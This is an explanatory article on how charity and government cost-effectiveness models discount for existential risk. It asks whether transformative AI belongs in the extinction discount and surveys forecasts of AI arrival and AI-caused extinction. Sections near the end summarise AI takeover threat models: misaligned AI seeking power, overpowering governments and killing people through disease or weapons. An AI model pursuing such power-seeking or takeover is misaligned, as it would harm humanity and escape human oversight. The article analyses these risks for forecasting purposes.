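# Transformative AI in existential-risk models: precise arrival dates, an uncertain link to extinction, and the case for an explicit AI term

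## What is an existential-risk model, and where can transformative AI enter it?

An existential-risk model estimates the probability of human extinction, or of another disaster from which humanity never recovers, and uses that estimate to calculate what a project is worth. Charity evaluators, government economists and philosophers build such models because a project such as a vaccine programme or a change in the law can help people for decades, but only while there are still people to help.

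Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, is hard to include in existential-risk models. Some researchers think it could kill everyone, while others think it will change the world so much that today's forecasts will be useless. Forecasters have estimated when it will arrive, but we can't infer from an arrival date whether it will kill anyone.

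### A small cost-effectiveness estimate

Suppose a charity spends $100,000 on persuading a government to limit the salt in bread, and the new rule prevents 100 DALYs a year for 20 years. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is one year of healthy life lost. Dying ten years early counts as ten DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition that researchers weight at 0.2 (where 0 is full health and 1 is as bad as death) counts as two. The salt rule prevents 2,000 DALYs at a cost of $50 each, which an evaluator can compare with the cost per DALY of bed nets or cash transfers.

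The $50 figure weights a DALY prevented in year 20 the same as one prevented next year. Economists usually give later benefits less weight by multiplying each year's benefit by a discount factor, 1/(1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate and t is the number of years from now. With r at 3.5%, the factor for year 20 is about 0.50, the total falls from 2,000 DALYs to about 1,421, and the cost per DALY rises to $70. With r at 1.5%, the factor for year 20 is 0.74 and the cost per DALY is $58.

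Both rates come from HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British government's guidance for officials who appraise public spending. The 3.5% rate has three parts. Half a percentage point is for pure time preference, which is society's preference for having a benefit now rather than later. Two points are for rising incomes, since the Treasury expects consumption per person to grow by 2% a year and an extra pound benefits people less when they are richer. The remaining point is for catastrophe, meaning unpredictable disasters that appraisals do not normally consider. The rate for health is 1.5% because the Treasury drops the two points for income, since a year of life does not lose its value as people get richer.

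For anyone who works in DALYs, impatience and catastrophe are therefore the only remaining reasons to discount, and many economists reject impatience. Nicholas Stern rejected it in the *Stern Review*, his 2006 report on the economics of climate change, as had many before him, including Frank Ramsey, who called the practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928. Stern accepted discounting money because later generations may be richer, but the only sound reason he found for discounting their welfare was that they might not exist. The Treasury partly accepts this view. In its guidance, it asks officials to rerun any appraisal that looks more than 50 years ahead without the half point for impatience.

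### The chance that nobody is there

If a project's benefits depend on people being alive, an analyst needs the probability that they will be. The usual tool is the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard of extinction is M every year, humanity survives one year with probability 1 − M and t years with probability (1 − M)^t.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show how a constant annual extinction probability M affects a forecast of welfare. Extinction occurs in year T with probability (1 − M)^T × M, and only the benefits up to that year count. Summing over all possible extinction years multiplies the benefit of year t by (1 − M)^t, which has the same effect as discounting it for impatience at about M a year. They also explain why extinction belongs in the discount rate when individual death may not. Families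 and countries replace their dead with children, but nothing replaces the species. Where births exactly balance deaths, individual mortality cancels out of their formula and only the extinction hazard remains.

The existential-risk discount is the reduction an analyst makes to future benefits because people may not be alive to receive them. It is based on the background rate, the yearly chance of catastrophe, which the analyst assumes the project does not affect. The *Stern Review* illustrates this risk with a meteorite, an outside shock unconnected with the policy under study.

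Stern set the extinction rate, δ, at 0.1% a year. He calculated the chance that the world still exists after t years as e^(−δt), which assumes that disaster strikes at random at a constant rate (a Poisson process). Over a century, this gives a 9.5% chance of extinction. Stern thought even this rate was rather high, because a species facing it would probably not have lasted as long as ours has, and he saw little case for a higher one. At 1.5% a year, the chance of extinction within a century would be 78%.

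A constant rate is a strong assumption over long periods. At 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, which is roughly how long people have farmed. Uncertainty about the rate also affects the chance of survival. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or zero, it still averages 0.1%, but the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 57%, compared with 37% if the rate is known to be 0.1%.

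The Treasury's allowance for catastrophe is 1% a year, ten times Stern's rate. If that were the yearly chance of extinction, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a century, and officials are very unlikely to mean that. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review commissioned by the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) found that the 1% combines existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified amounts. They recommend that the Treasury deal with each separately.

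This confusion is old. When the Treasury introduced the allowance in 2003, it was thinking of an event devastating enough to eliminate all the returns from a policy, or at least alter them "radically and unpredictably". Its examples included new technology, natural disasters and major wars. Freeman and Groom traced the 1% figure to four earlier studies, of which three estimated an ordinary person's risk of dying and only one considered human extinction.

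### Ord's 1 in 6, and how to turn it into a yearly rate

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that humanity faced a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years. This is a wider category than Stern's. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as an irreversible collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia.

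To use the figure in a model that runs year by year, an analyst has to convert it:

1. A 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe leaves a 5 in 6 chance of avoiding it, or 0.8333.
2. Let s be the chance of getting safely through any one year, and assume it is the same every year. Then s^100 = 0.8333.
3. The hundredth root of 0.8333 is 0.99818, so s = 0.99818.
4. The yearly hazard is 1 − 0.99818 = 0.00182, or about 0.18%.

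Dividing 1 in 6 by 100 gives 0.167%, which is slightly too low because a later year's hazard applies only if humanity has survived until then.

Ord's and Stern's rates both have little effect on a short project. In the salt example, discounting at Ord's 0.18% a year raises the cost per DALY from $50 to about $51. If a project has equal benefits every year for a century, Ord's rate removes nearly nine years' worth of benefits, and Stern's 0.1% removes about five.

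The 0.18% figure relies heavily on judgement. Ord warned that each of his estimates for particular dangers could easily be three times too high or too low. If the same factor applies to the total, the yearly rate could be anything from about 0.06% to 0.7%. Even that range may be too narrow. In the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA doubted that anyone can yet be sure of even the order of magnitude.

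Most of the total comes from AI. Ord put the risk from "unaligned" AI, roughly AI whose goals conflict with those of people, at 1 in 10 for the century, against 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. The same four steps convert the 1 in 10 to 0.105% a year for AI alone, slightly more than the rate Stern used for all dangers combined. If the dangers are independent, the rest together come to about 0.077% a year. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord concentrates on an AI system that seizes control but also mentions a slow handover of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems, and that he does not state which of these the 1 in 10 includes.

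The difference between existential catastrophe and extinction matters when counting DALYs. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI that takes over and permanently disempowers people without killing them all. Those people might still have heart attacks, and the salt rule might still prevent some, so an analyst who discounts at the full 0.18% excludes years in which there would still be people to help. Where benefits are measured in money, Freeman and Groom explain that the two kinds of disaster can move the discount rate in opposite directions. The rate should rise if society may cease to exist, because saving for its future would be futile, but fall if society may survive in poverty, because today's savings would then be worth more to it than usual.

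Estimates like these also become outdated. About four years after the book, Ord judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that the risk from climate change was lower than he had thought and the risk from nuclear war was higher. Language models had replaced game-playing agents as the leading AI systems, so the threat he had focused on no longer applied directly. Some of the world's largest companies had also joined the AI race.

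### Four ways to treat transformative AI

A constant risk of 0.18% a year suits dangers like supervolcanic eruptions, which are about as likely in one decade as in the next. It suits AI less well if the danger depends on a technology that arrives at a particular time. A modeller needs two quantities to describe AI's part separately. The arrival distribution, F(t), is the probability that transformative AI has arrived by year t. The conditional extinction probability, q, is the probability that transformative AI, once it arrives, causes human extinction.

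Arrival has its own hazard rate, which is easy to confuse with a risk of death. If a forecaster puts F at 20% for the end of one year and 28% for the end of the next, the hazard of arrival in the second year is the 8-point increase divided by the 80% chance that AI had not yet arrived, or 10%. To get a chance of extinction, the modeller must multiply this chance of arrival by q. If q is 5%, the result is 0.5%.

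Analysts have four main options, and they differ in which of the two quantities they call for:

- An analyst who leaves AI out makes no forecast of its arrival, and in effect lets the world carry on as if it never came. AI then adds nothing to the chance of extinction, and any discount for survival comes from other dangers.
- A horizon cut-off needs a date or a distribution for arrival, because the analyst counts none of the project's effects after that point. It needs no view on extinction at all, since people may be alive and thriving in a world where nobody can now tell what the project would still be doing for them.
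- With AI's risk spread evenly inside a general rate, arrival has no date, and the danger is the same next year as in eighty years' time. The rate includes some chance that AI causes extinction, but a reader cannot separate it from the other dangers or work back to q.
- With an explicit AI term, the danger follows the arrival forecast, F(t), and is greatest in the years when arrival is most likely. Extinction then follows with probability q, which the analyst has to state openly, either as one number or as a range.

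An analyst who prefers ranges can use Monte Carlo simulation, running the model thousands of times with q and the arrival date drawn at random on each run, and then look at the spread of the results.

People do not always choose one of these treatments deliberately. Someone who borrows Stern's 0.1% has probably left AI out, since the examples in the *Stern Review* are a meteorite, nuclear war and an outbreak of disease. Borrowing Ord's 1 in 6 means including his 1 in 10 for AI, spread over the century. The Treasury's 2003 wording is harder to classify. Its single percentage point covered both events that wipe out a project's returns, which could include extinction, and events that alter them unpredictably, which are closer to a horizon cut-off.

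## How precisely is the arrival of transformative AI forecast, and how uncertain is its link to extinction?

An explicit AI term needs an arrival distribution, F(t), and a conditional extinction probability, q, and forecasters have published estimates that bear on both. The arrival estimates are firmer because researchers can check them against trends and interim results. They are still imprecise, with published medians ranging from 2030 to 2116 depending on who answers and what counts as arrival. Researchers have no comparable record for checking extinction estimates. In the largest forecasting tournament on the subject, the most worried group's probability of extinction from AI was more than 12 times the least worried group's.

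### When forecasters expect it

Some of the earliest dates come from Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. In mid-2026, the median of its users' combined forecast for the first "general AI" was November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. To count, a single system has to pass a set of tests that includes assembling a model car and holding a long conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as an AI. Users expected a "weakly general" AI sooner, in September 2027. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes this as a system that can do whatever a typical college graduate finds easy, such as answering school-leavers' maths questions.

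Experts expect a longer wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

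Those years leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, so a modeller has to adjust for it. Multiplying the cumulative probabilities by 80% gives a rough F(t) of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses a model to estimate when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and it would come before transformative AI. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published the model. By August the group's dates had become slightly earlier again.

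That month's post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), includes a version simple enough to calculate by hand. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If current uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives about 44 months.

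*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116.

The best source for what experts and superforecasters expected in 2022 is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast dangers to humanity. They estimated when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems from job interviews and learn an old video game quickly. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median of 2046 for the experts, with a 90% range from 2029 to 2097. The superforecasters' median was 2060,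 with a range from 2035 to 2120. Her post also includes the Metaculus forecast from when the tournament ended.

| Forecasters | What has to arrive | Median in 2022 | Latest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Weakly general AI | 2028 | September 2027 (mid-2026) |
| Metaculus users | General AI | 2040 | November 2030 (mid-2026) |
| AI researchers in Grace and colleagues | Machines better at every task | 2060 | 2047 (October 2023) |
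| AI researchers in Grace and colleagues | Machines better at every occupation | 2164 | 2116 (October 2023) |
| Superforecasters | Tournament's tests in 2022, LEAP's AGI in 2026 | 2060 | 2047, if before 2100 (May 2026) |
| Experts | Tournament's tests in 2022, LEAP's AGI in 2026 | 2046 | 2050, if before 2100 (May 2026) |

Where the question stayed the same, the median forecast moved earlier, by about ten years for general AI on Metaculus and by 13 years for the researchers' forecast about tasks. The experts' move from 2046 to 2050 probably doesn't mean they have become more doubtful, since the two panels had different members and LEAP's definition is much harder to satisfy.

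### A median year is not a precise date

The median Metaculus forecast is November 2030, but half of the probability lies outside an eight-year window around that date. The median has also moved in both directions. It was April 2030 in an earlier snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), when about 1,500 people had taken part. By late October 2025 it was June 2033, according to a Metaculus page by Anthony (2020), and within a year it had returned to 2030. An analyst who used the median in a model would have had to revise it twice, by about three years each time.

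A precise forecast can still be wrong. The Decoder reported a median forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI, down from October 2042 about a year earlier, but the forecasting question was still open in mid-2026.

How the milestone is defined affects the forecast more than most of these revisions do. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the researchers' median forecasts for the two are about 70 years apart, and Grace and colleagues can't fully explain why. The wording of the question also matters. When respondents were asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, their answers put machines that outperform people at every task 17 years away, compared with 34 years when they were asked for the chance by particular years.

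The tournament's superforecasters were no more consistent. About 30 of them gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a follow-up survey of 78 superforecasters, the median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%, even though the deadline was 20 years later. When the organisers replaced AGI with "transformative AI", which they defined as world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak within a year, the chance by 2070 fell to 3.8%. That last definition is probably the closest to AI on the scale of the industrial revolution, and it has some of the lowest arrival forecasts, while most of the early dates are for other definitions.

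Some forecasts also depend on conditions that are easily omitted when they are quoted. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Even under that assumption, one of the modellers thought the model's output overconfident and cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025) objected that the question was about how the panel itself would later judge the scenarios. The institute then corrected its report, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

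For a project that lasts about a decade, forecasts of AI's arrival differ widely, but within limits. The Metaculus forecast gives a 75% chance of general AI by late 2036, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. This roughly fourfold difference is partly due to different definitions.

### The tournament's forecasts of extinction

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of the participants were superforecasters, and the others specialised in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's pandemic forecasts, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the merged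 groups debated the forecasts and submitted new ones.

The organisers wanted to reward accuracy, but forecasts for dates as late as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes. So for years after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which people earn points for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. They also gave prizes for good written explanations.

Extinction by AI meant that AI would kill everyone or reduce the population below 5,000. Grace and colleagues list each group's median for 2100, with a 95% confidence interval for that median:

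| Group | AI extinction by 2100 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The highest median is 12.5 times the lowest. The intervals show only how precisely the tournament estimated each group's typical view, so they are narrower than the spread of opinion within the group.

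The relative gap between the AI experts' and superforecasters' risk estimates was larger for nearer dates. Based on the medians in a second post by Hadshar with the institute, the experts' estimate was 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100, 37 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030. Superforecasters put the risk by 2030 at one in a million.

Debate barely narrowed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even though they were offered money to persuade others. Commenters on the announcement suspected that the experts were an unusual sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half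 of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been more open to strange-sounding dangers.

Each of these medians combines the chance that AI arrives with the chance that it then kills everyone, so none of them is q. In the follow-up survey, which came closer, respondents gave the chance of human extinction assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters gave 1% for 2100 and 3% for 2200, while AI experts gave 6% and 7%. The question did not require AI to be the cause of extinction, so these figures only approximate q.

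In the follow-up, AI experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about what happens after AGI arrives. The experts gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2070, about 1.5 times the superforecasters' 13%, but their probability of extinction by 2100, given arrival, was six times as high. With the economic definition of transformative AI, the disagreement was more evenly split, with the groups differing fourfold on arrival and threefold on extinction.

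### What other surveys add

AI researchers gave higher numbers, but Grace and colleagues had asked them a broader question, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, researchers answered four variants of this question, including one about "extremely bad" outcomes. The median answer was 5% for three variants and 10% for the other, so small changes of wording mattered little.

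The choice of average mattered more. In one variant the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. A modeller who multiplies probabilities by losses may prefer the mean, which here is about three times the median.

The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used nearly the same question to survey people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject, and their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. Estimates from prominent individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The people listed do not all mean the same thing by "doom", which explains part of the 10,000-fold gap.

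In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts how likely it was that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years, a lesser disaster than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if progress is rapid. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave 12% for a disaster of the same size, and its superforecasters gave 2.13%. The panels differ, so this is weak evidence about trends, but it gives no sign that fears of catastrophe grew as forecast arrival dates came closer.

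Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Only 168 people had answered that question, compared with about 1,900 for the one on the date of general AI.

All of these figures may depend on the format in which people give probabilities. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower. An employee of the institute thought that the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, because they had firmer views or more practice with probability. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would change the figures in the table.

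### Why arrival is the firmer forecast

Forecasters can extrapolate from trends to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project can fit its model to coding uplift, the leading AI company's revenue, or the length of software tasks that AI can complete. It can also compare its past scenarios with events, and it estimates that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025.

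Forecasts of near-term AI progress can be checked quickly. In April 2026 the best AI model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. The median LEAP expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The record of these forecasts is poor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose answers are now known. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Across four such AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Despite this record, arrival forecasts are firmer than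 estimates of the link to extinction, because people can find and correct errors like these.

Across the tournament's resolved questions, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The experts' better results on AI progress therefore don't show that their 3% estimate of extinction risk is better than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Forecasts usually start from a base rate, but extinction lacks one. Humanity's long survival limits how high the risk from supervolcanoes could plausibly be, but transformative AI did not exist during that time. In *AI Reference Classes*, Groff (2023) tried to build a starting point from events that an AI takeover or AI-caused extinction might resemble. He called the result rough and dependent on subjective judgement, since someone has to choose the comparisons and decide how much weight to give each one.

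The extinction forecasts also cannot be usefully tested soon. No one could score them after an extinction, and human survival through the end of 2030 would fit the superforecasters' estimate of one in a million about as well as the AI experts' estimate of one in 5,000.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, was an attempt to address this. The best scorers in both groups gave lower risk estimates than their peers, at 0.088% by 2100 for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, although only five experts were in that top set. If people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting the world, these lower figures deserve more weight. Hadshar's post raises a doubt about this link, since superforecasters did better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group who have spent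 a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

Smaller AI disasters might eventually provide some evidence about extinction risk. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. Forecasters would learn something about accidents and defences from such an event, but they would still be far from knowing the chance that everyone dies.

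### From arrival to extinction, one step at a time

After transformative AI arrives, several more things have to go wrong before it causes extinction. The arguments that tournament participants made, as Hadshar summarises them, fall into four steps:

- **Misalignment or misuse.** The AI is unaligned, or someone uses it to kill. Optimists expected safety research to keep growing, with AI's help. Pessimists thought it was falling behind, and that developers might get only a few attempts.
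- **Ability.** The AI needs a way to kill on a huge scale. Participants suggested engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, nanobots and attacks on supply chains, while doubters considered the logistics extremely challenging.
- **Failure of defences.** People would fight back, and AI could strengthen security as well as weaken it. But people might also hand critical systems to AI because it runs them more efficiently.
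- **Death of everyone.** Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to bear the cost of hunting them down. It might still kill them as a side effect, for example by using up resources they need or by cooling the planet.

Suppose two analysts disagree by a factor of two at every step. The numbers below are invented, and each applies only if the earlier steps have happened.

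| Step | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment or misuse | 40% | 20% |
| Ability | 50% | 25% |
| Failure of defences | 50% | 25% |
| Death of everyone | 60% | 30% |
| All four (q) | 6% | 0.375% |

Neither analyst holds an extreme view about any one step, but A's q is 16 times B's.

Real estimates are also sensitive to changes in each step. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned a 65% chance to advanced planning systems becoming feasible by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to build them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous ones, and 65% to some systems then seeking power in very damaging ways. The product is about 14%. Subtracting ten percentage points from each step lowers it to 6%, and adding ten raises it to 25%. After including further steps, Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by this route.

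Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also mislead. If many routes lead to the same outcome, its total probability can be high even if any one route is unlikely, and some participants argued that AI would only need to succeed once. People may also err in the same direction at every step. In the tournament, those who gave high risks for AI tended to give high risks for nuclear war and disease as well, which suggests that a general outlook influenced their answers along with the details of each danger.

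### Takeover is a different event

Many of the most alarming statements about AI don't say how likely extinction is. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) explains that he meant a situation such as AI overpowering governments and making decisions that people used to make. He did not give a probability of extinction.

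In his lectures (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), Christiano put the chance of takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, though he expects them to do better. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he has no mathematical model behind the number and described any figure as subjective opinion. In September he had given a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of their own deaths, which implies a great many deaths but not necessarily extinction.

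Others who have tried to separate takeover from extinction think takeover is more likely. Groff's comparisons put AI's expected degree of control over the world far above the odds of extinction. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone, and guesses that the chance of extinction after a takeover is about 25%. If that guess is right, a model that used Christiano's 15% for takeover as the chance of extinction would overstate the risk about fourfold, even if the 15% were right.

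## Why do some charity evaluators leave AI out of their extinction discount?

Charity evaluators that have explained their discount rates give various reasons for leaving AI out, or none. The head of one doubts the danger, another borrowed a government rate, and a third made a broad allowance for unforeseen events without naming AI. None cites the wide disagreement among forecasters about whether AI will kill everyone, though an evaluator might decide that this disagreement makes any number worthless. Some evaluators do include AI, usually inside a general rate.

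### CEARCH's discount for nuclear war

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) looks for unusually cost-effective causes and makes grants to them. CEARCH's *Shallow Report on Hypertension* is an early estimate of what a campaign for a salt tax is worth. The researchers projected the burden of high blood pressure up to 2089, when it falls to zero in their model, and reduced each year's benefits for three reasons:

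- A government might repeal the tax. Few countries tax salt, and none of those had repealed the tax, so CEARCH used the record of taxes on sugary drinks, which gave 0.4% a year.
- The world might be destroyed first. CEARCH's "general existential risk discount" for this is 0.07% a year.
- Something that nobody can identify today might end the benefits, such as another organisation deciding to solve the problem. CEARCH allowed 0.1% a year.

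The 0.07% comes from nuclear war alone. CEARCH averaged several published estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war, including accidental war, with most of the weight on superforecasters. It distrusted the historical record because the only nuclear attacks happened before two sides could destroy each other, and it thought experts were bad at long-range forecasts. It then divided the average by ten because a nuclear war might not kill everyone, so the average must have been about 0.7% a year. It left out supervolcanoes and asteroids as too unlikely to matter, and the passage does not mention AI.

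An annual extinction risk of 0.07% is high for nuclear war alone. It compounds to 6.8% over a century, while Ord gave nuclear war a 0.1% chance of causing any kind of existential catastrophe. CEARCH's figure happens to be close to the 0.077% a year that Ord's estimates imply for all dangers except AI, so an analyst who shared Ord's views could have kept CEARCH's discount and added 0.105% a year for AI.

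The separate 0.1% probably doesn't cover AI. CEARCH meant it for factors that it "cannot identify in the present", and many people had already identified AI as a danger.

CEARCH's method for nuclear war would also work for AI. It needs the chance of an event and the chance that the event kills everyone. For AI, these are the arrival forecast and q. No past nuclear war provides evidence for the second number, so CEARCH used a round one-tenth. An evaluator that accepts such a rough estimate for nuclear war can't easily object that AI's link to extinction is too uncertain to estimate.

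The omission made little difference to the result. Adding Ord's 0.105% would have removed about 7% of the benefits in 2089 and less in every earlier year. CEARCH's estimate fell far more for other reasons. It started at 190,927 DALYs per $100,000, about 300 times as cost-effective as the top charities of GiveWell, an American evaluator, and was down to 49,419 DALYs, or about 80 times, in CEARCH's *Intermediate Report on Hypertension*. The biggest cause was probably higher costs, after CEARCH decided that a campaign would need three years in each country instead of one.

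Kudymowa and Hu report that CEARCH later cut its existential-risk discount to about 0.003% a year and kept the 0.1% for unknown factors. The new existential-risk rate compounds to about 0.3% over a century. GiveWell commissioned their report, *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2023.

### Joel Tan's reasons in 2025

CEARCH's managing director explained his view of AI two years after finishing the hypertension research. *Deep Report on Hypertension* (Tan, 2023) had lowered the estimate again, to 23,168 DALYs per $100,000. On 31 July 2025, Vasco Grilo asked in the comments whether CEARCH had considered advanced AI, and whether its discount rates and disease projections still made sense if computers would probably be able to do all remote work in about 20 years, as the AI researcher Ege Erdil had estimated. Grilo added that counting benefits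 for only five or ten years would remove nearly all the value of a campaign for soda taxes, though he did not favor so short a cutoff himself.

Tan replied that CEARCH applied standard discounts for global catastrophes but was "generally more sceptical" about AI. He doubted "paperclipping", a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI that aims to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into them. He also doubted forecasts of extremely fast economic growth.

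He accepted that if the growth came anyway, there might be a case for discounting projects that raise incomes, because extra money helps people less when they are richer. But he argued that preventing diseases of affluence, such as hypertension, would be worth more, because these diseases would get worse as people grew richer and ate and drank more of what harms them. Grilo said this made sense.

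Tan's point about health applies to a world where people survive AI's arrival, so it counts against a horizon cut-off but is irrelevant to q. Even in that world, the effect could go either way. *Coefficient Giving RFP* (Mousa, 2026), a large grantmaker's call for research proposals, describes a future in which AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years. If that progress included a cheap cure for high blood pressure, salt policy would be worth much less.

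His doubts about paperclipping are relevant to q, but he didn't quantify them. The tournament's superforecasters, the least worried group, gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, or about 0.005% a year. On nuclear war, CEARCH had trusted superforecasters most. If it did the same for AI, the AI term would be larger than CEARCH's whole later discount of 0.003%, although it would reduce the benefits in 2089 by only about 0.3%.

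Tan gave these reasons in 2025, so they may not explain the early report. CEARCH may have considered AI at the time and rejected it, or may not have thought of it.

### Giving What We Can's borrowed rate

Giving What We Can asks people to pledge a share of their income, usually 10%, to effective charities. To work out what a new pledge is worth, it has to value donations that may arrive decades later. In its evaluation of 2020 to 2022, it discounted these donations at 3.5% a year in its best guess and 5% in a more conservative version. The 3.5% is the standard rate in the UK Treasury's Green Book.

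GWWC's researchers calculated that Ord's 1 in 6 estimate of existential risk would justify a discount of only about 0.2% a year, and they thought that changes in the cost-effectiveness of charities mattered more. If donors keep finding better ways to give, later donations could do more good than earlier ones, which might cancel out even a high risk of catastrophe. The researchers expected to remain very uncertain however long they worked on the question, so they chose a rate that others could recognise and check. Similarly, they wrote in *GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, the product of two months' work, that they had not aimed for a comprehensive or "academically" correct answer.

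An evaluator that borrows the Treasury's rate may still be including AI risk. One of the 3.5 percentage points is for catastrophe, and new technology was among the Treasury's original examples. That point is more than five times the yearly rate implied by Ord's 1 in 6, so it is easily large enough to cover his estimate of AI risk. But nobody can tell how much of it is for AI, and a reader who thinks AI is ten times more dangerous than Ord does has no separate AI term to adjust.

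Giving What We Can described the unchecked development of advanced AI as one of the most pressing risks to humanity's future in its *April news* (2025), so it did not choose this rate out of a belief that AI was harmless. One of its researchers, speaking personally, was unsure what transformative AI should mean for the organisation's work.

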